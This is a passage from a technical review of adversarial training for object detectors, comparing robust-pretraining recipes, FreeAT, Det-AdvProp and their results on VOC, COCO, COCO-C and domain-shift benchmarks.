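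As late as August 2026, *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* ranked RobustDet above MTD and CWAT based on the 2022 scores and did not cite the retest. Yet RobustDet looks much weaker in the paper's own experiment. The researchers built RobustDet's discriminator and mixed filters into a Faster R-CNN for BDD100K, a dataset of driving scenes, and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD on the sum of the label and box losses, with a budget of 16/255.

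| Faster R-CNN on BDD100K | Clean mAP | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.2 | 0.18 |
| With RobustDet's filters | 19.8 | 6.2 |

The rebuilt detector lost a third of its clean accuracy, compared with less than 3% for the original SSD, and under attack it kept about a third of what remained. It was also large and slow, at 643 MB and 11 frames per second, because each mixed filter takes up four times the space of an ordinary one. The researchers suggest that better training settings would raise both scores. They don't state the step size of their attack, so an attack with smaller steps might well lower the 6.2 score.

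## Controlled comparisons of pretraining, backbones and detector designs

In the retest, plain adversarial training, MTD and CWAT all scored about 20 points of AP50 under a classification attack on VOC, so better training losses no longer seemed to help. Li and colleagues looked at the starting weights instead. Earlier methods usually started from a backbone trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and introduced attacked images only when training on the much smaller detection dataset. Such a backbone is easy to fool, and theory suggests that robust learning needs far more images than VOC or COCO contains. They therefore started from a backbone already trained to classify attacked ImageNet images.

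### The recipe

Their recipe has three steps:

1. Load an adversarially pretrained backbone. In the VOC experiments this was a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, that Salman and colleagues had trained on attacked ImageNet images and released.
2. Attach the detector's usual layers and train the whole detector on attacked images from the detection dataset.
3. Update the weights with AdamW, an optimiser that scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, and give the backbone a tenth of the usual learning rate.

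The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. The newly attached layers need large updates because they learn from scratch, but large updates to the backbone could overwrite the robustness it learned on ImageNet. The recipe does not change the detector's structure and works with any of the earlier training losses. Li and colleagues tested it with three of those losses on VOC, using a budget of 8/255 and the same 20-step attacks as in the retest. The scores are AP50, with the old recipe's first.

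| Detector | Training loss | Clean, old → new | Classification attack, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Plain | 58.5 → 69.7 | 19.0 → 32.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | MTD | 60.0 → 70.0 | 18.2 → 30.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | CWAT | 58.2 → 69.0 | 19.1 → 32.2 |
| SSD | Plain | 54.8 → 58.2 | 20.7 → 25.2 |
| SSD | MTD | 55.3 → 58.3 | 19.6 → 25.1 |
| SSD | CWAT | 54.2 → 57.4 | 21.0 → 27.7 |

Both clean and attacked scores rose in every row. An undefended Faster R-CNN scores 80.4 on clean images. Plain adversarial training used to lower that score by 21.9 points and now lowers it by 10.7. SSD gained much less. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to input size, since their SSD takes 300 by 300 pixel images and their Faster R-CNN takes 1000 by 600. The choice of loss still makes little difference on Faster R-CNN, though CWAT leads by 2.5 points on SSD under attack.

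### How FreeAT reuses gradients

Full PGD training is slow because it discards most of what it computes. As backpropagation works backwards from the loss, it can produce the gradient for every weight, and one further step gives the gradient for every pixel. Each PGD attack step uses the pixel gradients and discards the weight gradients, which only the final pass uses.

FreeAT, which other researchers developed for classifiers, uses both gradients from every pass. The program adds the current perturbation $\delta$ to a batch of photographs and runs one forward and one backward pass. It updates the weights, and then updates the perturbation by

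$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta + \epsilon \cdot \text{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\big).$$

It repeats this $m$ times on the same batch before moving to the next one, and carries $\delta$ over. Li and colleagues used $m = 4$. With a budget of 8, the change to one pixel might be 0, +8, 0 and −8 over the four passes, if the gradient is positive once and then negative twice. The detector trains on all four versions. CWAT had already used the same technique.

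To limit total computation, the program also divides the number of epochs (passes through the dataset) by $m$. With $m = 4$, a 24-epoch schedule becomes six epochs in which each batch appears four times, so the detector makes as many forward and backward passes as in ordinary training.

| Training (Faster R-CNN, VOC) | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeAT, $m=2$ | 75.7 | 25.7 | 45.9 |
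| FreeAT, $m=4$ | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |
| FreeAT, $m=6$ | 64.7 | 31.1 | 49.7 |
| Full PGD, 10 steps | 68.9 | 32.4 | 51.3 |

FreeAT with four repeats and full PGD differ by less than a point in every column. FreeAT probably works because one update barely changes the detector, so a perturbation built against the previous version still fools the current one. Li and colleagues list the training time of full PGD as "20×". The unit seems to be the standard 12-epoch detection schedule, because ten attack steps on a 24-epoch schedule come to about 20 such units. FreeAT used two units, so full PGD took roughly ten times as long.

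With $m = 2$ repeats per batch, the detector loses only 4.7 points of clean accuracy against the undefended one, and its 25.7 under attack still beats every detector trained with the old recipe. The first pass on each new batch uses a perturbation built for other images, which is little more than noise. With two repeats, half of all updates use these weak perturbations, which would explain both the high clean accuracy and the lower robustness. Six repeats give worse results than four on both clean and attacked images, perhaps because the detector then goes through the dataset only four times.

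FreeAT changes each pixel by the full perturbation budget at every step, and the attacks that had made RobustDet look robust did the same. Detectors trained with FreeAT still hold up against attacks with steps a quarter as large, so training with such large steps was not enough on its own to cause RobustDet's failure.

Most adversarial training on ImageNet uses two or three PGD steps, so it takes three or four times as much compute as ordinary pretraining. Researchers have released many adversarially pretrained models, so detectors with common backbones need no new pretraining, but the YOLO family does because its backbones are custom-built. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) left YOLO out of *PBCAT*, their study of defences against physical attacks, because no adversarially pretrained weights existed for it. On eight NVIDIA 3090 graphics cards, their adversarial training of detectors on COCO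 took 34 hours for Faster R-CNN, 26 for FCOS and 32 for DN-DETR.

### Which ingredient does the work

The recipe changes the backbone's weights, the optimiser and the learning rate at once. To separate their effects, Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on VOC with different combinations of these settings, each time using plain adversarial training for 24 epochs.

| Starting backbone | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean | Classification attack |
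|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from ImageNet | SGD | full | 44.6 | 15.7 |
| Ordinary, from ImageNet | AdamW | full | 48.4 | 18.3 |
| Ordinary, from a VOC detector | SGD | full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Ordinary, from a VOC detector | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Robust, from ImageNet | SGD | full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Robust, from ImageNet | SGD | one tenth | 67.9 | 31.1 |
| Robust, from ImageNet | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
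| Robust, from ImageNet | AdamW | one tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| Robust, from ImageNet | AdamW | zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |

SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the older standard optimiser. The third row is the old recipe. Changing only its backbone to the robust one adds 6.2 points on clean images and 10.0 under attack. Cutting the backbone's learning rate to a tenth then adds 3.2 and 2.1, and switching to AdamW adds 1.8 and 1.1. With the changes made in this order, pretraining accounts for about three quarters of the gain under attack and a little over half of the gain on clean images.

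The split depends on the order of the changes, however. With AdamW at the full learning rate, the robust backbone scores 54.2 and 21.2, nearly the same as an ordinary backbone under the same settings. The large updates apparently erased what the backbone had learned from ImageNet, even though the detector was trained on attacked images throughout. Li and colleagues found that any backbone learning rate between a hundredth and a tenth of the normal rate worked (67.5 to 69.7 on clean images), but a fifth was too high and cut the clean score to 63.4.

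The frozen backbone was never trained on detection images, yet the detector built on it scored 30.0 under attack, within 2.2 points of the full recipe. This is the strongest evidence that nearly all of the robustness was already in the ImageNet weights. Li and colleagues did not test an ordinary backbone with the reduced learning rate, but this gap in the comparison is small, because a low rate can hardly preserve robustness that such a backbone lacks.

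Longer training could not replace robust pretraining. With an ordinary backbone, ten times as many epochs of adversarial training brought small improvements that levelled off far below the recipe's results. The recipe's advantage therefore does not come only from the extra training time that ImageNet pretraining adds.

In *FROD*, Awais, Lyu and colleagues (2023) found that using an adversarially trained classifier as a backbone was not enough to make a detector robust. They had to modify the backbone, and they also added a late phase of adversarial training and a loss that makes the detector imitate another model. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' results, because every detector in their comparison, including the one with the frozen backbone, had its detection head trained on attacked images.

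### Three detectors on COCO

Li and colleagues then trained one detector of each main type on COCO, with a perturbation budget of 4/255: the two-stage Faster R-CNN, the one-stage FCOS and the transformer detector DN-DETR. All three have ResNet-50 backbones. "Old" means plain adversarial training from an ordinary backbone, and "new" means the same training with the recipe. The scores are AP50.

| Detector | Training | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | Class-wise attack |
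|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Standard | 62.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | Old | 41.2 | 18.6 | 33.7 | 22.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | New | 49.3 | 25.5 | 40.5 | 29.3 |
| FCOS | Standard | 60.9 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| FCOS | Old | 35.6 | 17.7 | 33.9 | 16.6 |
| FCOS | New | 46.6 | 25.2 | 44.4 | 24.0 |
| DN-DETR | Standard | 61.9 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| DN-DETR | Old | 44.8 | 18.4 | 43.6 | 17.5 |
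| DN-DETR | New | 49.1 | 27.7 | 43.8 | 27.4 |

The recipe adds 7 to 9 points under the classification attack and 4 to 11 points on clean images. DN-DETR gains the least on clean images, partly because it had lost less to begin with. It gains almost nothing under the localisation attack.

On unaltered photographs, the new detectors score 12.9, 14.3 and 12.8 AP50 points lower than the standard ones, a loss of between a fifth and a quarter. On COCO's stricter main metric, Faster R-CNN falls from 40.5 to 29.9. Attacks with a budget of 4/255 then remove roughly half of the remaining AP50. Users who expect no attacks therefore lose accuracy without any benefit, and under attack the new detectors still perform far worse than standard detectors do on unaltered photographs.

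### Backbone against head

Li and colleagues concluded from these experiments that the backbone matters more for robustness than the detection head. They offered several kinds of evidence, some much stronger than others.

Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR have very different heads, yet their new versions score 25.5, 25.2 and 27.7 under the classification attack. This similarity is suggestive, but the three detectors also have nearly equal clean scores before any defence, and they were already within a point of each other under the old recipe. Their scores differ more under the class-wise attack, with Faster R-CNN at 29.3 and FCOS at 24.0. The detectors' worst scores across the three attacks are 25.5, 24.0 and 27.4 respectively, which is still a narrow range.

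Changing the backbone produced larger differences. ConvNeXt-T is a newer convolutional network with about as many parameters as ResNet-50, larger filters and fewer activation functions. Its adversarially trained version classifies 48.8% of ImageNet images correctly under AutoAttack, against 36.4% for the ResNet-50. Li and colleagues also tried a ConvNeXt-T from a different research group that reached only 44.4%. The comparison between the two ConvNeXt-T models is the best controlled of the set, since they differ only in the quality of their pretraining and share the same detector and later training. Each cell gives AP50 on COCO for clean images and then under the classification attack.

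| Detector | ResNet-50 (36.4%) | ConvNeXt-T (44.4%) | ConvNeXt-T (48.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 49.3 / 25.5 | 52.9 / 29.8 | 55.4 / 32.4 |
| FCOS | 46.6 / 25.2 | 51.4 / 29.5 | 53.8 / 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 49.1 / 27.7 | 51.6 / 28.9 | 52.0 / 32.0 |

For every detector, a backbone that is more robust on ImageNet makes the detector more robust on COCO and improves its clean accuracy. Changing the backbone raises a detector's score under attack by 4.3 to 6.9 points, while the score varies by at most 2.5 points among detectors with the same backbone. Between a third and just over half of the backbone's advantage on ImageNet carries over to detection.

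Li and colleagues also computed attacks on one detector and applied them to another. The attacked images did more harm to a detector that had the same backbone as the original target but a different head than to one with a different backbone. Size doesn't explain this, because DN-DETR's backbone and head have similar numbers of parameters (23 and 20 million). Detectors that share a backbone design seem to share many of its weaknesses.

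If the backbone matters more, moving computation into it should improve robustness. Li and colleagues added three blocks to ConvNeXt-T, pretrained the larger network adversarially, and shrank the detector heads to offset the added computation. They cut the head channels in Faster R-CNN and FCOS from 256 to 192 and removed three of DN-DETR's six encoder layers.

| Detector | Clean, before → after | Classification attack, before → after | Images per second, before → after |
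|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 55.4 → 56.5 | 32.4 → 33.3 | 25.4 → 25.6 |
| FCOS | 53.8 → 55.0 | 31.7 → 33.3 | 24.5 → 25.3 |
| DN-DETR | 52.0 → 53.0 | 32.0 → 32.8 | 20.0 → 20.1 |

All scores improved and none of the detectors got slower, which is useful in practice. The results are weaker evidence for the general claim, because the gains are only about a point, each comes from a single run, and two of the three detectors improved more on clean images than under attack. A better balance of computation might also have helped an ordinary detector.

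Their explanation is that small errors grow as they pass through a network. If the early layers keep the disturbance small, the later ones have less to correct, whereas a head that receives badly corrupted features can do little to repair them. To check this, they split an ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-50, into two parts with equal numbers of parameters and trained only one part on attacked images. Accuracy under PGD was 38.6% when they trained the early part and 9.9% when they trained the late part. This result is consistent with the explanation, but the size of the gap probably overstates the support for it. ResNet-50 has most of its parameters in its last few blocks, so an equal split by parameters puts most of the layers in the early part. Both parts also belong to the backbone, so the experiment doesn't directly test detection heads.

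The same recipe also helped with panoptic segmentation, where Li and colleagues reached a quality score of 20.6 under attack, compared with 15.9 for an earlier defence tested against a weaker attack. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) describes a similar method for models that label every pixel. It also starts from existing robust ImageNet backbones, so it needs no extra pretraining.

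### Small objects

Every detector still scores poorly on small objects, which COCO defines as those covering less than 32 by 32 pixels. The figures below are for the ResNet-50 detectors and use COCO's main score, so they are lower than the AP50 values above.

| Detector | Small objects: standard, clean | Small objects: new recipe, clean | Small objects: new recipe, attacked | Large objects: new recipe, clean | Large objects: new recipe, attacked |
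|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 24.3 | 15.0 | 5.6 | 40.7 | 22.2 |
| FCOS | 26.4 | 16.4 | 6.4 | 40.8 | 22.4 |
| DN-DETR | 19.4 | 12.5 | 5.3 | 49.6 | 26.7 |

Adversarial training cuts Faster R-CNN's clean score by 38% on small objects and by 23% on large ones, which start at 52.6. The attack then removes 63% of the remaining score on small objects and 45% on large ones. Small objects lose a larger share under attack in all three detectors. Li and colleagues' conclusion that robustness at each size follows clean accuracy at that size therefore holds for the ranking of sizes but not for the proportions lost.

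Faster R-CNN and FCOS detect objects on feature grids of several resolutions, which is meant to help with small objects, while this version of DN-DETR uses a single grid. Without any defence, the detectors with several grids score 5 to 7 points higher on clean images. After adversarial training, all three detectors score within about a point of each other under attack. Li and colleagues suspect that the extra grids stop working properly once the features are corrupted. A better backbone helps only a little. With ConvNeXt-T, the detectors score between 7.1 and 8.6 on small objects under attack. For traffic cameras and drones, where most objects of interest are distant, these are the relevant scores, and an AP50 of 32 greatly overstates performance.

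### Larger backbones, transformers and open-vocabulary detectors

The largest backbone Li and colleagues tested was a slightly extended ConvNeXt-T. The best ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison of robust classifiers keeps 62.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 13 points more than Li and colleagues' best backbone. If a third to a half of that difference carried over to a detector, it would gain roughly five to seven points under attack. This estimate is extrapolated from three sets of weights and two network designs, all convolutional.

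Later work on undefended models gives only limited support. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compares 61 detectors under PGD and a closely related attack. Detectors with transformer backbones did only marginally better than those with convolutional ones. The number of parameters had a moderate effect, smaller than the effects of backbone type and of how the detector proposes boxes. GLIP, which takes class names as text, was among the few detectors that stood out for robustness, but only with a large backbone. Since these detectors had no adversarial training, the results can't show whether robust pretraining helps large backbones more or less than small ones.

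*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) seems to contradict Li and colleagues. It tested Faster R-CNN person detectors built on eight frozen ResNet-50 backbones, one trained with labels and seven without. MoCoV3, the most robust backbone on ImageNet, kept 40.5% accuracy under attack, but its detector scored 18.5 under a patch attack. DINO's backbone kept only 34.2%, but its detector scored 22.0. All eight detectors lost 75% to 85% of their scores, and Çağatan and colleagues suggest that task-specific parts of a detector may override the robustness of its backbone.

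None of those backbones had been adversarially trained, so the differences in robustness between them were small and incidental. The detection heads were not trained on attacked images either, and *FROD* had already shown that a robust backbone is not enough without further measures. The study is good evidence that ImageNet robustness does not automatically transfer to a detector, but it does little to refute the claim that a strongly robust backbone helps when the rest of the detector is also trained on attacked images.

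More seriously, the finding that heads matter little seems to hold for the family of attacks used in training but to fail outside it. Li, Zhu and colleagues took detectors trained with the recipe against small pixel changes and tested them on clothing textures designed to hide people. Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR had scored close together under the attack they had trained on. Under one texture, they scored 30.5, 30.1 and 0.0 respectively, and under another, 39.6, 17.7 and 0.1.

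Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate every patch to every other, are now common as backbones, but evidence on robust versions in detectors is scarce. *Mind the Detail* (2025) describes one case, a detector called ViTDet applied to magnetic resonance scans. Its training objective for the backbone $g_\phi$ is

$$\min_\phi \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le r} \big\| g_\phi(x_i + \delta) - g_{\text{org}}(x_i) \big\|_2^2,$$

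where $g_{\text{org}}$ is a frozen copy of the original backbone. The inner step looks for the change to image $x_i$ that moves the features furthest from those of the original network on the clean image, and the outer step pulls them back. The method needs no labels, so it can turn an existing backbone into a more robust one without repeating its pretraining. Training on a large set of varied everyday photographs even worked better than training on the scans themselves. The robust backbone was there to supply the semantically meaningful gradients that the paper's method depends on, however, and not to resist an attacker, so it remains an open question whether this cheaper route would match adversarial pretraining on ImageNet.

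Vision-language encoders, which learn from images paired with text, are the most obvious source of stronger backbones. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained one from scratch on attacked images at web scale. Its accuracy on attacked ImageNet images was about 20 points higher than that of the previous best robust encoders. They tested the encoder on classification and used it in a chatbot that they tested on image captioning and question answering, but they did not test it on detection. However, in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), robust versions of CLIP, the best-known vision-language encoder, did worse than the ordinary version in most tests on naturally difficult images.

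Open-vocabulary detectors use such encoders to find objects that the user names in words. They would be a natural test of the recipe, but there appears to be no published attempt to train one adversarially. The closest evidence comes from *Robust Onion* (2026), which studies visual noise rather than attacks. It reports that open-vocabulary detectors with similar vision backbones are about equally robust to noise, whatever their overall design or pretraining, and that text prompts do little to recover the lost information. Noise affects the early layers most, which agrees with Li and colleagues' account of how errors grow. If attacks behave like noise in this respect, a robust vision backbone would again be the place to start, though an attacker can also target the step that matches image features to words.

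## Tests on clean images, natural corruptions and new domains

Even with robust pretraining, Li and colleagues' COCO detectors score about 13 to 14 points of AP50 lower on ordinary photographs than undefended ones. That is a poor bargain for the many users whose images nobody attacks. With a much smaller perturbation budget, however, adversarial images can raise accuracy on ordinary photographs. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, showed this with a method called Det-AdvProp. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who developed CWAT.)

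### How Det-AdvProp works

The idea comes from AdvProp, which uses adversarial images to make classifiers more accurate. Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned a detector on a backbone trained with AdvProp on ImageNet. The backbone classified images more accurately than an ordinary one, by 0.6 points on clean images in one case, but the advantage disappeared in the detector on both clean and corrupted images. Li and colleagues similarly found that large weight updates erased their backbone's robustness. By contrast, *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2022) reports that some corruption-resistant ImageNet networks transfer their resistance well to downstream tasks when the backbone stays frozen.

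Chen and colleagues therefore moved the adversarial images into detection training itself. For each batch of photographs, the program does the following:

1. Attack each image as MTD does, once on the classification loss and once on the localisation loss, and keep the altered copy with the higher total loss. The budget is only 1/255.
2. Run the clean images and the kept copies through the same weights, but with separate normalisation statistics.
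3. Add the two losses and update the weights once.

The training objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[ L_{\text{det}}(x; \theta) + L_{\text{det}}(\hat{x}; \theta) \big],$$

where $x$ is the clean image and $\hat{x}$ the kept copy. MTD's objective contains only the second term.

Det-AdvProp keeps two sets of batch-normalisation statistics, a main set for clean images and an auxiliary set for attacked ones. Batch normalisation subtracts each feature's average over a batch and divides by its standard deviation. During training it also keeps running averages of both numbers to use at test time. Attacked images produce features with different averages, so statistics from a mixed batch fit neither kind of image. For example, suppose a feature has a mean of 2 on clean images and 3 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. A half-and-half batch then has a mean of 2.5 and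 a standard deviation of 1.12, so a typical clean value of 2 becomes −0.45 instead of 0. Det-AdvProp discards the auxiliary set after training, so the finished detector is no larger or slower than an ordinary one. Training takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

Chen and colleagues also tried a version with three sets of statistics, one for each kind of attacked image and one for clean images. It kept the largest share of its accuracy on corrupted images, but its accuracy on clean images did not improve.

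### Results on COCO and its corrupted copy

They trained six sizes of EfficientDet, a family of one-stage detectors, from D0, with fewer than 4 million parameters, to the much larger D5. They measured robustness on COCO-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, to the COCO validation images at five strengths each. A detector's COCO-C score is its average over all 75 versions. The scores below are COCO's main mAP, not AP50. "Adversarial training" means Zhang and Wang's method at the same budget of 1/255, and AutoAugment is a set of ordinary image changes, such as rotations, that an automated search selected for a different detector.

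| Training | D1: clean | D1: corrupted | D1: share kept | D3: clean | D3: corrupted | D3: share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 | 24.4 | 61% | 46.8 | 28.8 | 62% |
| AutoAugment | 40.1 | 25.1 | 63% | 47.0 | 29.6 | 63% |
| Adversarial training | 38.0 | 24.7 | 65% | 45.3 | 29.9 | 66% |
| Det-AdvProp | 40.5 | 25.6 | 63% | 47.6 | 30.8 | 65% |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 points on D1 and 1.5 on D3, even at an eighth of the usual VOC budget. It still scores slightly higher than ordinary training on corrupted images, because it retains a larger share of its lower clean score. Det-AdvProp retains a slightly smaller share than adversarial training, but it has the highest clean score of the three and also the highest score on corrupted images.

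The table doesn't show whether the clean images or the separate statistics are responsible, because Det-AdvProp adds both and so do all the variants that Chen and colleagues compared. The D1 detector was also trained on a weaker attack, which pushes the detector towards randomly chosen wrong labels instead of simply raising its loss. With the stronger attack, D1 scored 40.1 on clean images, just below ordinary training, and 26.1 on corrupted ones, so there is still a trade-off for small networks at a budget of 1/255. D3 and the larger D4 and D5 did better on both with the stronger attack. Chen and colleagues chose the attack for each network by its clean accuracy, apparently on the same validation images used for the published scores, which may slightly inflate the small networks' results.

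Det-AdvProp's gains on clean images are modest, between 0.3 and 0.8 points across the six model sizes, and some of that comes from the extra computation. When Chen and colleagues gave ordinary training three times as many epochs, D1 rose to 40.3 and D3 to 47.0, so Det-AdvProp led by only 0.2 and 0.6. Longer training did not help on corrupted images, where Det-AdvProp gained from 0.8 points on D0 to 2.7 on D4. The largest gains came under random noise, with more than 4 points for Gaussian noise. Random noise is the corruption most like the training attack, since both change every pixel a little.

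In *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022) retested Det-AdvProp on small detectors and compared it with their method, DAT. DAT uses a generative network that encodes an image as a grid of entries from a learned list of visual patterns, then redraws it. An attack on the image changes some of the entries, and the detector trains on the redrawn image. These images look more natural than ordinary adversarial ones, and their normalisation statistics stay close to those of clean images, so DAT doesn't need separate statistics for them. Each table cell gives the mAP on COCO, then on COCO-C.

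| Detector (input size) | Ordinary | Det-AdvProp | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-Lite0 (320) | 26.4 / 16.1 | 26.3 / 16.4 | 27.3 / 17.9 |
| EfficientDet-Lite1 (384) | 31.5 / 19.4 | 31.8 / 20.2 | 32.3 / 21.3 |
| YOLOv3 (320) | 35.9 / 18.4 | 35.7 / 19.3 | 36.0 / 20.6 |
| YOLOv3 (416) | 40.3 / 21.2 | 40.7 / 22.6 | 40.4 / 23.4 |

Det-AdvProp improves results on corrupted images for all four detectors, though by only 0.3 points on Lite0. On clean images, it makes two of the four slightly worse. DAT does better on corrupted images throughout, but redrawing large images takes so much memory that Mao and colleagues tested it only on inputs smaller than 512 pixels.

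### Why this is not a defence against strong attacks

Chen and colleagues report no scores under attack. They use "robustness" to mean resistance to corruptions and to a change of dataset, so their results aren't comparable with those of MTD or CWAT, which were tested against attacks with budgets that reached 8/255 and higher.

This training probably gives little protection, because its attack takes only one step and changes each pixel by at most 1/255. At test time the detector also normalises every image with the clean statistics, and training never used that combination of weights and statistics on attacked images. In Mao and colleagues' classification experiments, AdvProp raised a vision transformer's accuracy under a one-step attack from 44.3% to 72.4%, but accuracy on a set of images computed to fool other models rose only from 45.2% to 45.5%. This suggests that the gain is specific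 to the kind of attack used in training, though the comparison is loose because that transformer has no batch normalisation, which AdvProp was designed around.

Robustness to strong attacks conflicts with accuracy on clean images because an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can erase or reverse fine texture. A detector that must withstand such an attacker has to stop relying on texture, even on clean photographs where it is useful. A budget of 1/255 leaves most of the texture in place, so the altered image is more like an extra training photograph, chosen to be slightly harder than the original.

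Two of Chen and colleagues' other results fit this reading. With single-class detectors, Det-AdvProp gained 3.3 points on donuts, which appear in only 1,585 training images, and 0.3 points on people, who appear in 66,808. Its clean gains also grew to as much as 2.1 points when the detectors started from random weights instead of an ImageNet backbone. Tsipras and colleagues had likewise found that adversarial training could raise a classifier's clean accuracy when training images were scarce. The budget has to stay small, however. With the weaker attack, raising it from 1/255 to 2/255 cut D1's score from 40.5 to 40.0, below its score with ordinary training, while D5's rose from 51.5 to 51.7.

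### Drawings, fog and other new domains

Chen and colleagues tested their COCO-trained detectors under domain shift by running them on PASCAL VOC 2012 without retraining. Det-AdvProp raised the mAP of D1 from 60.8 to 61.2 and that of D5 from 67.4 to 68.2. VOC is a mild test because it also consists of everyday photographs and has fewer classes. The gains are about the same size as on COCO, so they may reflect better detection in general rather than greater robustness to domain shift.

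Fujii, Kera and Kawamoto (2021) ran a harder test in *Adversarially Trained Object Detector for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They trained YOLOv3 on one dataset, using only adversarial images, and tested it on another. The images again came from a one-step attack with a budget of 1/255. The scores are AP50, averaged over three runs. The Fréchet distance measures how far apart the two datasets are in the detector's features.

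| Trained on | Tested on | Fréchet distance | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC photographs | Clip art | 44.2 | 37.6 | 45.3 |
| VOC photographs | Watercolours | 42.1 | 49.2 | 55.3 |
| VOC photographs | Comics | 59.0 | 26.7 | 29.5 |
| Cityscapes street scenes | The same scenes with simulated fog | 9.6 | 27.2 | 9.5 |

Adversarial training helps a detector trained on photographs to recognise objects in drawings, but badly hurts its accuracy in fog. Fujii and colleagues explain this with the same kind of fragile features that Tsipras and colleagues described. Fine texture learned from photographs is useless in drawings, so a detector that ignores it loses nothing and relies on shapes that carry over. Fog leaves enough of the original texture for an ordinary detector to use. Fujii and colleagues propose measuring the Fréchet distance between the training images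 and the new domain, and using adversarial training only when it is large. When they repainted VOC test images in the style of other pictures, the advantage of adversarial training grew with the distance. The rule holds less well across the real datasets, where comics are furthest from the training images but gain the least.

The fog result needs caution.

A loss of nearly two thirds is far larger than anything Chen and colleagues saw at the same budget. The adversarially trained detector may have been poor even without fog, but the tables don't include its score on fog-free street scenes. Cityscapes has only 2,975 training images, and shrinking wide street scenes to 416 pixels leaves many pedestrians and cars very small, the size at which adversarially trained detectors do worst. The comparison therefore shows that adversarial training can fail badly on a small dataset of street scenes,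 but not that fog caused the failure.

Fujii and colleagues also varied the attack used in training. Detectors trained with one-step and ten-step attacks performed similarly on the drawings, as did those trained with attacks on the total loss and those trained with MTD, which chooses among separate losses. These methods are known to produce different degrees of robustness to attack, so a detector's performance on new domains seems to depend little on that robustness.

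*COCO-O*, by Mao, Chen and colleagues, presents a benchmark of the same name with 6,782 real images of COCO's classes in six unusual forms: bad weather, paintings, cartoons, tattoos, sketches and handmade objects. The benchmark allows a comparison of Det-AdvProp, RobustDet and Stylized-Aug. Dong and colleagues trained RobustDet with attacks of 8/255, while Stylized-Aug redraws training photographs in other artistic styles and uses no attack.

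| Detector | Training | COCO | COCO-O | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 37.4 | 16.4 | 44% |
| Faster R-CNN | Stylized-Aug | 36.1 | 20.4 | 57% |
| EfficientDet-D1 | Ordinary | 40.2 | 22.0 | 55% |
| EfficientDet-D1 | Det-AdvProp | 40.8 | 22.9 | 56% |
| SSD | Ordinary | 42.0 | 18.7 | 45% |
| SSD | RobustDet | 31.0 | 13.7 | 44% |

Mao and colleagues conclude that adversarially robust detectors generalise poorly to these images. RobustDet scores 5 points lower than the ordinary SSD, but both keep about the same share of their COCO score, so the gap looks like the usual drop in clean accuracy carried over to another dataset. The SSD's 42.0 matches the AP50 that Dong and colleagues published, so the two SSD rows are probably AP50 and only the shares are comparable with the other rows. RobustDet is also an odd choice to represent adversarial training, because small-step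 attacks broke it. Of the three methods, Stylized-Aug gains the most by far, but it loses 1.3 points on COCO.

### Recent evidence

Nobody appears to have tested the stronger detectors of the last few years, such as those trained with Li and colleagues' recipe, on COCO-C or COCO-O. The closest recent results are for undefended detectors, classifiers and rival methods.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* also tested its undefended detectors on corrupted images. It found no correlation between detectors' scores under attack and their scores on these images, but clean mAP predicted the corrupted scores well. This agrees with Fujii and colleagues, but the comparison is weak because it uses each detector's worst result over all corruptions. Nearly every detector failed on simulated motion blur and fog, which left little variation to correlate. The 2026 tests in which robust versions of CLIP did worse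 than the ordinary one are more direct evidence, though they concern classification.

A more obvious remedy for bad weather is to train on images of it. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) trained three sizes of YOLO11 with varying proportions of foggy images. Including some fog raised the average mAP on foggy test images and made it vary much less as the fog thickened. Switching from a mixture to only foggy images made less difference. This approach works when the developer knows what conditions to expect. For unknown conditions, *Prototype-Anchored Generalized Manifold Regression for Unknown-Domain Object Detection* (2026) sorts existing methods into those that learn features independent of the conditions and those that vary the training images, mostly at random. Its examples don't include adversarial training with small pixel changes.

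New camera positions are a further problem because each has its own angle, altitude and light, and needs its own labelled images. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) had fewer than 1,000 training images of cars seen from above and judged adversarial training too unstable for so little data. Instead, they blacked out the backgrounds and pasted patches of random pixels onto the cars, then mixed the original images back in so that the detector would not learn to treat every unmasked region as a car. The detector's average confidence on clean images stayed above 0.90. This figure is not mAP, so it can't be compared with the clean-accuracy losses in the COCO experiments.

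## Tests against digital attacks not used in training

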